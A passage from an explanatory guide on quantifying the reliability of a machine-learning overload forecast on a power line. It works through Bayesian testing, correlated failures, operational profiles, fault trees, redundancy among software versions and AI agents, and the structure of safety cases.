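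According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validating software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. Quantifying reliability seems worthwhile for the line function, given its modest target and 40 demands a year.

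### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can combine prior evidence with test results. Before the tests, the assessor expresses a belief about the pfd as a *prior*, a probability distribution over its possible values, and then updates it with the results. The prior is the weak point because few assessors can honestly give a probability for every possible pfd, and a distribution chosen for mathematical convenience may be more optimistic than the assessor intended.

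*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "75 percent confident that the pfd is at most 0.02". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim. If θ is the assessor's confidence that the pfd is at most ε, and b is the required bound, the least confidence after n successes is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ).

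The worst prior puts the favourable belief at ε, the highest value it allows, and the remaining belief just above b. A function with a failure probability just above b breaks the requirement but is more likely to pass the tests than one that fails more often.

For the line function, with θ = 0.75, ε = 0.02 and b = 0.1, confidence reaches 95 percent after 22 successes. With θ = 0.5, it takes 35. Good prior evidence therefore saves about four months of testing. Testing to the stricter target of b = 0.001 remains impractical, because even a 75 percent belief that the pfd is at most 0.0002 leaves 2,306 demands, which would take 58 years.

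A calculation that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without failure. Suppose the line function has passed 22 demands and the assessor started with the 75 percent belief. Under the paper's formula, the chance of a year with no missed overload, meaning 40 more successes, could be as low as 40 percent. In this worst case, the rest of the belief sits at a pfd of about 0.05 rather than slightly above 0.1, because a function with a pfd of 0.05 could well have passed 22 demands and still miss one of the next 40. The company can accept this, since its budget allows four misses a year, but it should not promise a year without any.

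### Tests that depend on one another

The calculations so far assume that each demand is a fresh trial, but the line's overloads come in clusters and its forecast errors tend to follow one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this with two numbers. One is the pfd x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of passing n tests is then

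(1 − x) · ( 1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x) )ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, a failure makes no difference to the next demand and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. Now take x = 0.001, λ = 0.9 and n = 2,995. The fraction inside the brackets is 0.1 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.0001, so

0.999 × (1 − 0.0001001)²⁹⁹⁴ ≈ 0.74.

A system with a pfd of 0.001 would pass the test of 2,995 demands 74 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Its failures come in runs of ten on average, so the runs are ten times rarer than single failures would be, and the whole test could easily fall between two of them. The test would need about 29,900 demands to bring the chance of passing back to 5 percent.

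The effect is milder at the line's target pfd of 0.1. If a missed overload is followed by another miss half the time, a function with that pfd has an 18 percent chance of passing 29 demands, and the company needs 52 demands without a miss. It could instead count each evening as one trial and require 29 evenings without a miss, which would take nearly two and a half years at a dozen such evenings a year.

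An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao include uncertainty about it in the assessor's prior beliefs. Their example uses the target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the hardwired secondary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software-based primary system had to meet only 10⁻³. If tests are independent, 99 percent confidence in 10⁻⁴ requires about 46,000 failure-free demands. Salako and Zhao consider three assessors who were 60, 63 and 83 percent confident in the target before testing. Each gave a 5 percent chance that failures cluster and another 5 percent that they tend to alternate with successes. The possibility of alternation made no noticeable difference, but the possibility of clustering made confidence rise more slowly, peak and then fall towards zero as the successes continued.

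More successes can reduce confidence, counterintuitive as that seems, because the assessor has not ruled out the extreme case of a system with λ = 1, which either passes every test or fails every test. If its pfd is just above 10⁻⁴, such a system has a 99.99 percent chance of passing any number of tests. A good system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has only a 14 percent chance of passing 200,000. After 200,000 passes, the extreme case is therefore much more probable relative to the good system than it was at the start.

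*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who can state only part of their belief. In its baseline example, the assessor is 75 percent confident before testing that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁵. With 5 percent doubt about clustering, the minimum confidence that the pfd meets the 10⁻⁴ target peaks at about 90 percent near 35,000 demands, then drops to 67 percent by 200,000. Ignoring the doubt would give nearly 99 percent at 35,000.

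The result is better for a reactor protection system so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 70 percent confident of this. Confidence then never falls as successes accumulate, because a faultless system also passes every test, but it cannot rise above

0.7 / (0.7 + (1 − 10⁻⁴)φ),

where φ is the doubt about clustering. A φ of 5 percent limits confidence to 93 percent. To get beyond 95 percent, the assessor must bring φ below about 3.7 percent with other evidence, for example by showing that the system resets completely between demands or that the test cases were not unusually easy. Nobody can claim a 70 percent chance that a neural network makes no errors, so this relief is not available for the line forecast.

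An isolated failure can even raise confidence, because it shows that failures do not always come in long runs. But after each failure, the assessor needs a lot more testing to make the same claim. The method models dependence only between one demand and the next, and it assumes that the pfd stays constant, so it cannot represent a seasonal pattern or a software update.

### An uncertain operational profile

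A change in the operational profile can push the pfd over its limit. Suppose the line forecast has these miss rates.

| Situation | Share of overloads | Miss rate | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold evening | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| Storm | 30% | 4% | 0.012 |
| Neighbouring line out of service | 10% | 25% | 0.025 |
| All | 100% | | 0.043 |

The total of 0.043 is within the forecast's budget of 0.05. If a year of heavy maintenance doubles the share of outages to 20 percent and cold evenings fall to 50 percent, the total rises to 0.067.

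Language models show the same effect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading tasks and 55.2 percent on another. A user whose tasks were 80 percent the first kind and 20 percent the second would get about 84 percent correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 62 percent. A supplier's single reliability figure therefore means little without the mix of tasks used to calculate it.

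The company knows its own mix only from a short record. If last year's 40 overloads comprised 24 on cold evenings, 12 in storms and 4 during outages, the true share of outages could differ noticeably from 10 percent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language models working together, allows for this by calculating a range of profiles. The calculation adds a few imaginary demands to the log, which could belong to any situation. With two added to the line's 40, the share of outages lies between 4/42 and 6/42. The pfd then lies between 0.041 and 0.053, so uncertainty about the mix alone makes it unclear whether the pfd is within the 0.05 budget.

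An earlier paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), applies the same weighted sum to classifiers, but replaces the situations with thousands of small cells of possible inputs. The method estimates how often real inputs fall in each cell, multiplies that by the error rate measured on random inputs from the cell, and adds up the products. One test used points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells. The unweighted average error over all cells was 0.30 percent, but the weighted figure was 0.49 percent, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

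The ordinary error on test data was 1.8 percent, nearly four times the weighted figure, and an assessor should be wary of the lower number. Many cells contained no data to show the right answer, so Dong and colleagues used a vote among the classifier's own predictions instead. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, this method counts it as right. They state this assumption and expect later research to relax it. Photographs have too many possible cells, so for those they compress each image to a few numbers and then assess only a sample.

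Wrong answers in the records distort any of these estimates. If the meter on the line reads 10 MW low, an overload of 505 MW is recorded as a harmless 495 MW, and the log doesn't show that the function missed it. If the records show only half of all misses, a function with a pfd of 0.1 passes 29 demands 23 percent of the time, and the company needs 59 demands to make the same claim.

### Reliability in each situation

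Suppose the forecast catches all 40 of last year's overloads. We can then be 95 percent confident that its overall probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 7.2 percent. At the same confidence, the bound is 12 percent for cold evenings (24 overloads), 22 percent for storms (12 overloads) and 53 percent for outages (4 overloads). The overall figure looks reassuring mainly because most overloads are of the easier kinds.

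In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (August 2026) published a method for keeping such estimates separate. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, for example by weather and time of day, and estimate the probability of success and its uncertainty for each one. When the situation is unclear, they split the evidence. If there is an 80 percent chance that a failure occurred in a storm, they add 0.8 failures to the storm record and 0.2 to the other. They then combine the estimates with the frequency of each situation to get an overall figure.

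In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the method recovered the known failure rates, though its estimates were less certain for the rare situations. Herd and colleagues then applied it to a learned detector on 10,000 road images. The results for people were as follows.

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
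| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimates include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter only when data are scarce. When the detector missed the only truck in a foggy night scene, the method gave a detection rate of 33 percent with high uncertainty, whereas the raw count would give zero. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate stayed between 21.7 and 28.3 percent whether the starting belief was pessimistic or optimistic. The combined figure for all situations was again 65.3 percent, but its stated uncertainty was 21 times larger than when all the counts were pooled.

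Herd and colleagues place the foggy case among those where detection seems adequate but needs more testing. That is too generous, because the detector found 5 of the 22 people. If those 22 results are independent, the detection rate is below about 42 percent with 95 percent confidence. They may not be independent, since one image can show several people.

The experiment supports separate estimates, but it used road images, and no one has yet shown that the method works as well on a power grid. It also treats a distant, half-hidden pedestrian like one directly ahead. Mislabelled conditions are another risk. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-day results to the foggy situation, even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. Adding more conditions soon leaves most situations with hardly any data, and the total omits any situation that nobody listed.

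### Oversampling rare and severe conditions

The line produces four overloads a year during outages, so the company would wait almost 15 years for 59 of them. Engineers can instead *oversample* this situation, or test it more often than it occurs, for example by running 400 simulated overloads.

| Situation | Share in real use | Tests | Misses | Weight per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold evening | 60% | 100 | 1 | 2.4 |
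| Storm | 30% | 100 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Neighbouring line out of service | 10% | 200 | 50 | 0.2 |

The forecast missed 55 of 400, or 13.8 percent, but this is not its pfd, because half of the tests came from a situation that supplies only a tenth of real overloads. The engineers have to weight each test by its share in real use divided by its share in the tests. For outages that is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. The pfd is then

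(2.4 × 1 + 1.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 50) / 400 = 0.043.

Reweighting matters even more when a supplier tests mostly on easy evenings, because without it the reported pfd will be too low.

An estimate of 0.043 does not yet show that the forecast meets its budget of 0.05, because the standard error of about 0.009 puts the 95 percent upper bound at roughly 0.058. The single miss on a cold evening adds a good deal to this uncertainty because it carries a weight of 2.4. The engineers would have got the most precise overall estimate from 400 tests by running about 148 cold evenings, 145 storms and 107 outages. Testing 200 outages makes sense if they mainly want to know how the forecast performs in outages, where a miss rate of 25 percent may be reason enough to hand control to the operators.

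The weights are only as accurate as the operational profile they come from, and the outage share here is estimated from four overloads. The tests within each situation must also be typical of it. If the engineers simulate only the worst storms on record, the 4 percent miss rate applies to those storms, and a weight based on all storms will overstate the pfd. The engineers would need to split storms by severity and find out how often each grade causes an overload.

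## Calculate system reliability and see where standard methods strain

To calculate the system's reliability, the company needs to combine the forecast's estimated miss rate with figures for the meters, the power stations and the relay. Reliability engineers have standard methods for this, developed mostly for hardware. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews how such methods apply to AI and concludes that the established principles still provide "a usable foundation", although new measurements and safeguards are urgently needed. Each method runs into a different difficulty with the line model.

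| Method | What it assumes | Does the line model fit? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | A failure is equally likely in any hour | No, misses bunch in cold spells and storms | Count misses per overload and measure the bunching |
| Fault tree | Causes are independent unless the tree shows a link | Only if the model shares nothing with its backup | Draw each shared cause as a separate event |
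| Redundancy | Spares seldom fail together | No for copies, partly for different models | Choose a backup that needs no forecast |
| Diagnostic coverage | Self-tests can recognise a failure | Only for the computer that runs the model | Measure how many wrong forecasts a monitor catches |
| Accelerated test | Stress speeds up failure by a known factor | Rarely | Weight the results by real frequencies, or use the test only to find faults |
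| Reliability growth | Repairs make failures rarer | Not always, since retraining can undo earlier gains | Compare versions on the same cases |

### Constant failure rates

Suppose a part in the relay can break without anyone noticing, at a constant rate of λ per year, and technicians test the relay every T years. A break then stays hidden for half of that interval on average, so

pfd ≈ λT/2.

With one hidden break in 50 years and a yearly test, this gives 0.02 × 1/2, or 0.01, the relay's assumed pfd. Testing every six months would halve the pfd.

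The formula is useless for the line model, because the model's failures are systematic and a routine test in October does not restore it to as-new condition. If the model missed an average of two overloads a year at a constant rate, only about 4 percent of years would contain a week with two or more misses. But if its misses occur on very cold evenings, a single cold spell could easily produce both.

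Pan and colleagues want engineers to record exposure, such as miles or hours of work, along with failures. For the line, exposure is the number of overloads, so a pfd describes the model better than an hourly rate. Engineers should also check how much the yearly failure counts vary. At a constant failure rate, the variance of these counts equals their mean. If the variance is four times the mean, the standard error is twice what the simple formula gives.

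### Fault trees and a shared transformer

A fault tree, like the one Pai used for the aircraft's sign detector, starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes, which a failure modes and effects analysis can supply. An overload on the line goes uncorrected only if the automatic function misses it and the relay also fails, so an AND gate joins these two events. The function misses the overload if the data is bad, the command is late, operators have suspended the function, or the forecast is wrong, so an OR gate joins these four causes.

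Dependence does little harm under the OR gate but can ruin the result under the AND gate. The company met its target of 0.001 by assuming that the function's misses (0.1) and the relay's failures (0.01) were independent. Now suppose that both depend on one instrument transformer, and that a fault in it makes both fail on 0.005 of demands. The total becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006,

which is six times the target. The company planned for one uncorrected overload in 25 years and would get one about every four. The fault itself would coincide with an overload only once in five years, so the company could easily approve the design and run it for years before anyone noticed.

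For hardware, engineers often allow for shared causes of failure with a *beta factor*, the fraction of a component's failures that would also disable its partner, commonly a few percent. With a beta factor of 5 percent, two relays with a pfd of 0.01 each would both fail on about 0.0006 of demands. The pair would fail about 17 times less often than one relay, compared with 100 times less often if the failures were independent.

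If the company knows nothing about dependence, the chance that both the function and the relay fail could be as high as 0.01, the relay's own pfd, so the company could claim no benefit from the function. Testing for joint failures is impractical, because showing that they occur on fewer than 0.001 of demands takes the same 75 years as before. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability. The engineers therefore have to remove the shared causes of failure they can find, here by giving the relay its own transformer, and argue from the design that few remain.

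### Programs written separately

Designers of critical software once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently and could vote on the output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests.

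Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

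Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer missed one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson point out that they studied a single application and that voting may still help, though less than the theory predicts.

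In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. If failures had been independent, the average for groups of three would have been below one.

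*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When a single model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30 percent.

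### Shared errors between learned models

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often AI agents fail together on the same task. Two copies of one language model worked through 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary code checked the results. One copy failed 39 percent of the tasks and the other 37 percent. Both copies failed 90 percent of the tasks that at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92. The first copy passed its work to the second, which may explain part of the correlation, but agents that never saw each other's work also tended to fail together.

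If two components each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.92, the probability that both components fail is about 0.0092, compared with 0.0001 if their failures were independent. The second component prevents only 8 percent of the first one's failures. In hardware terms, the beta factor is about 92 percent.

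That calculation extrapolates from agents that failed more than a third of their tasks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the correlation depends on the failure rates. They also report the odds ratio, which is less sensitive to those rates. It divides the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded, and it was about 784 for these agents. If the odds ratio stayed the same at p = 0.01, both components would fail with a probability of about 0.0070, which is still 70 times the probability if they failed independently.

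The 0.92 correlation cannot apply to the line function and its relay. With failure rates of 0.1 and 0.01, their correlation would be only 0.30 even if every relay failure coincided with a miss by the function.

For plant models, the correlation between two components' errors depends on what the components share. For two copies of the line model with the same inputs, it is 1. It is lower for different kinds of model trained on the same data. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two conventional learned models on 82,332 records of computer network traffic. Each was wrong about 19 to 20 percent of the time, and both were wrong on 13.4 percent of the records, 3.5 times as many as if their errors were independent. The correlation was 0.61. On hospital readmissions it was only 0.28, so no single figure will suit every plant.

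*An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) compares five models that forecast solar output. When the test days were chosen at random, the errors of the most distinctive model correlated at about 0.71 to 0.74 with those of the others. The correlations rose to between 0.81 and 0.88 in tests that moved forward through time, which are closer to real use.

These are correlations between the sizes of errors, not between failures, so they need to be converted into the probability that both models fail together. Suppose two line models have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.85, and each misses 5 percent of overloads. About 2.8 percent of overloads would then get past both models, compared with 0.25 percent if the errors were independent. A second model would be worth having, but it would cut the misses by less than half.

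Combining models helps most when they are of different kinds. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines 28 models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. Error correlations were often above 0.95 within families of similar models, but much weaker or even negative between families. Combining all the models improved the forecasts by 34 percent. The improvement would have been 97 percent if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

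Pairing the line model with the relay is better than pairing it with any second forecaster, because a sudden cold front that makes every forecast wrong does not stop the relay from working. The relay and the line model can still fail together because of a shared transformer, a shared power supply or a technician's mistake, so those are the causes to look for.

With three or more components, even good data on every pair do not determine the system's reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example of two sets of three components with the same individual and pairwise success rates. The probability that all three succeed is 0.39 in one set and 0.33 in the other. An engineer who fits the wrong standard formula to such data gets a wrong answer, and more data only narrow the interval around it. A safer method is to search every joint distribution that fits the measurements and report the lowest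 system reliability.

### The air traffic failure of August 2023

Identical copies of conventional software have the same weakness. NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, uses software with no learned model to extract the British part of each flight plan for controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how one plan stopped both the main system and its backup on 28 August 2023.

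The plan was valid and described a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The main system found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then searched for the exit point. The first two candidates were missing from the airline's original plan, so the system tried a third, DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The system therefore placed the exit from British airspace long before the entry.

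The main system treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep bad data from the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both were down within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. The review found no resulting safety incidents, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people.

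The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. They had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination. If each plan is treated as an independent trial, 15 million successes support a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per plan, with 95 percent confidence. Squaring this to account for the backup would give 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is meaningless because a plan that stops one copy also stops the other.

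NATS and its supplier told the review that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system. NATS uses different software in the backups of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but said cost was the main obstacle to doing so more widely. The grid company faces a similar choice. If it runs a copy of the line model on a second server, it should credit the copy in the safety case only with protecting against server failure.

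### Diagnostic coverage

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. If the checks catch 90 percent of the relay's hidden breaks, and technicians repair those at once, the rate of undetected breaks drops to 0.002 a year and the pfd drops from 0.01 to 0.001. This works because engineers can list the ways a relay breaks and design a check for each.

The computer that runs the line model can test its memory, or replay a stored input and compare the result with a stored answer. These checks reveal a damaged computer but not a wrong forecast from a working one. Suppose hardware faults make the system miss 0.001 of overloads and forecast errors make it miss 0.05. Checks that catch 99 percent of the hardware faults reduce the pfd only from 0.051 to about 0.050, yet a supplier could truthfully advertise 99 percent coverage.

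To cover forecast errors, the company needs a monitor whose detection rate it has measured. Disagreement between two models is an obvious signal, and the experiment by McDonnell and colleagues gives an idea of how useful it is. Averaging the two models' outputs underestimated severity, the dangerous kind of error there, in 4.8 percent of cases. Choosing the more severe answer whenever the models disagreed reduced this to 2.2 percent, so it covered about 55 percent of these errors. The models had agreed in 91 percent of the errors that remained.

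A better model can make this signal worse. When McDonnell and colleagues gave one of the two models a stronger configuration, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but the models disagreed less often and dangerous underestimates rose from 1.8 to 2.2 percent. An assessor should therefore measure the coverage again after any upgrade.

### Accelerated tests and reliability growth

Engineers can estimate the life of a capacitor by heating it. If the heat makes it age 50 times faster, 1,000 hours in an oven are equivalent to 50,000 hours in use. Engineers derive this factor from the physics of a known ageing process.

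Pan and colleagues list three ways to accelerate AI testing: running more cases, making the environment harsher and distorting the inputs. More cases and harsher conditions cause little trouble if engineers reweight the results to match the operational profile.

Test results from distorted inputs are harder to interpret. If 20 MW of artificial meter noise makes the line model miss 30 percent of overloads, no known factor converts that rate into the miss rate at the usual 5 MW. The test can still show where the model breaks down and whether the fallback takes over in time.

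*Reliability growth* models predict how much rarer failures will become as engineers find and repair faults. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair, which is reasonable only if the new version also does well on all the old test cases. The company should start a new failure count when that version goes into service.

Pan and colleagues demonstrate the method with 479 disengagements from driverless car road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an occasion when the car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, with 224 to Zoox's 58, but it had driven much further, so its rate per thousand miles was lower, at 0.08 against 0.59. Cruise's rate fell by about 7 percent a month and Pony AI's by about 14 percent.

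Waymo's rate seemed to fall by 2 percent a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as would be expected from a constant rate. After correcting for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from no change, and they recommend further monitoring instead of reporting progress.

The example supports, in a limited sense, the review's claim that standard methods provide a usable foundation. The methods showed what to record and prevented a false conclusion, but they did not give the probability of a dangerous failure, because a disengagement is not a crash and a car can behave dangerously without disengaging. The review's other two cases are an image classifier under artificial attack and a simulated car with injected errors. In the simulation, models that treated each module's errors as independent performed worse than a model in which an error in one module made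 errors in the others more likely.

Pan and colleagues point to a lack of field data that link each failure to exposure, software version and operating conditions. The grid company can collect such data for one forecaster and 40 overloads a year, so the foundation is usable now for the line model, but for AI agents that use tools and keep memories it is mostly a research plan.

### Bayesian networks and SafeML

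An ordinary fault tree gives each cause one fixed probability, but the line model is more reliable on some evenings than on others. A *Bayesian network* can include this variation. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and is unrelated to neural networks. Each effect has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes' states. When new evidence arrives, software uses Bayes' rule to recalculate the other probabilities.

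For the line, arrows run from the shared transformer to both the function and the relay. Before any evidence arrives, the diagram gives the same 0.006 as the corrected fault tree. Now suppose that a separate meter disagrees with the shared one. If this alarm catches 80 percent of transformer faults and goes off falsely in 1 percent of healthy cases, the probability of a fault becomes

0.8 × 0.005 / (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) ≈ 0.29.

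With an alarm, the chance that an overload would go uncorrected also rises to about 0.29, compared with about 0.002 without one. This is a good reason for operators to step in.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven one at a set distance. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs. A tool called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in the training images for the predicted sign, and flags the image as unfamiliar if they differ too much. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the one ahead and the quality of its sensors. It assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to a critical failure of the sign reader, which requires a simpler form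 of cruise control.

When SafeML flagged an image, the probability of the critical state rose from 0.04 to 0.54, even though the speed and distance were acceptable. Without SafeML, a misread sign could leave "fully safe" as the most probable state while the vehicle was exceeding the real speed limit. Two of the eight flagged examples were false alarms, in which the sign reader was right, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues report that SafeML also occasionally missed errors.

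The paper gives no source for the conditional probabilities in its tables. The rise to 0.54 therefore shows that the diagram responds in the intended direction, but it does not establish that the sign reader fails in 54 percent of flagged cases. Because the flag is only yes or no, a flagged image has the same effect whether it is slightly odd or very strange.

The grid company would need better numbers before it used such a diagram to decide when to hand over to operators. If the line model missed 18 of 60 overloads that had unfamiliar inputs, the table entry would be 0.30, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.19 to 0.43. But if only one overload in 20 has unfamiliar inputs, collecting 60 such cases would take 30 years. The engineers would have to use simulations or expert judgement instead, and then vary those estimates to see whether the decision changes.

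They would also have to draw the right arrows, because a missing arrow is an assumption of independence. If nobody includes the shared transformer, the Bayesian network gives the same wrong answer of 0.001 as simple multiplication.

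## Write the safety case and judge it

The company has to explain how the test results, the fault tree, the guard and the relay each support the conclusion that the line is safe enough, because they do not show this by themselves. The assessor has to look for flaws in that explanation.

### Claims, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three elements of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* establishes facts, as a test report does. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on evidence.

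Many weak safety cases go wrong in the step from a test result to the claim it should support. "The forecast led to the right order on all 59 overloads in the trial" describes what the engineers measured, but the company needs to know that the forecast misses fewer than 5 percent of overloads. The trial supports that second claim, with some confidence, only if the 59 overloads resemble future ones and are independent of each other. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates measured claims from useful ones in this way, and puts the conditions for an argument step in a *side-claim*, which needs support like any other claim.

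The distinction comes from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a strict method of the same name for writing safety cases. The smaller claims in each step must together guarantee the larger one. A reviewer can challenge any part of the case with a *defeater*, a claim that expresses a doubt. The company must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk, and it can keep the refuted ones on file so that later reviewers don't have to start again. The finished case should be *indefeasible*, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

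A learned model can meet that standard only if the claims about it allow for some errors. For example, "the forecast misses fewer than 5 percent of overloads" can still be true after one bad evening, unlike "the forecast is accurate".

### A safety case for the line

The top claim is that overloads on the line go uncorrected no more than once in 25 years on average.

The operating envelope covers present loads from 200 to 500 MW, temperatures from −10 to 35 °C, and at most one neighbouring line out of service. It is also limited to the exact version of the network that the engineers tested. Operators take over outside the envelope.

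Excluding outages from the envelope could cut the forecast's miss rate from 4.3 to 2 percent, but operators would then have to handle the overloads that occur during outages. The top claim therefore covers all 40 overloads a year, whether or not they fall inside the envelope.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt left over |
|---|---|---|
| State: bad data cause at most 1 missed overload in 100 | Engineers froze, delayed and deleted readings on a copy of the system | An error shared by all the meters would pass the checks |
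| Prediction: the forecast misses at most 5 overloads in 100 | No misses in 59 overloads over 18 months | The 59 overloads fell on only 18 evenings |
| Response: at most 1 order in 100 takes effect too late | Trial shifts with the real power stations | The trials took place in mild weather |
| Availability: the function is suspended or outside its envelope for at most 3 overloads in 100 | Control-room and weather logs | The function sent no orders during the trial, so operators had no needless shifts to complain about |
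| Relay: it fails on at most 1 overload in 100 | Failure records and yearly tests | The records come mostly from newer relays |
| Side-claim: no other cause of missed overloads matters | Failure modes and effects analysis, with an outside review | Some causes may have occurred to nobody |
| Side-claim: the function and the relay fail independently | Separate transformers and power supplies | The same technicians maintain both |

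The allowances for state, prediction, response and availability add up to the function's budget of 0.10. With the relay, that meets the target of 0.04 uncorrected overloads a year, or one in 25 years.

The doubt about the 18 evenings is the most serious. If each evening counts as one trial, 18 without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 15 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. The function as a whole could then miss 20 percent of overloads, and an overload would get past the relay every 12 or 13 years. The company can accept that risk openly while it collects more evenings, or it can delay, but it should include the figure either way.

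The function's own shifts can also cause harm, so the case needs a second top claim, that these shifts overload other lines no more than once in 25 years. If one shift in 1,000 would cause an overload, 700 shifts a year would cause 0.7 overloads a year, so the guard must stop about 94 percent of the harmful shifts. The evidence would be a review of the guard's code and simulations with each line out of service in turn. Some doubt would remain because the guard and the forecast use the same state estimate.

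### The six stages of AMLAS

The prediction claim needs more than a test result to support it, because the assessor also has to know how the developers built the model. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides the assurance work into six stages, each of which produces part of the argument.

1. *Safety scoping.* The team describes the system and its surroundings and gives the model its share of the safety requirements, worded so that they do not presuppose machine learning. For the line, the forecast must lead to action on 95 percent of overloads.
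2. *Safety requirements.* The team translates this into something developers can build and test, such as a recall of 0.95 on the overload half-hours.
3. *Data management.* The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The line's archive is inaccurate until engineers rebuild the loads that operators had reduced by hand.
4. *Model learning.* Developers train candidate models, record their design choices and test the results.
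5. *Model verification.* Verifiers check the chosen model against the safety requirements.
6. *Model deployment.* Engineers test the model inside the whole system and log its errors.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

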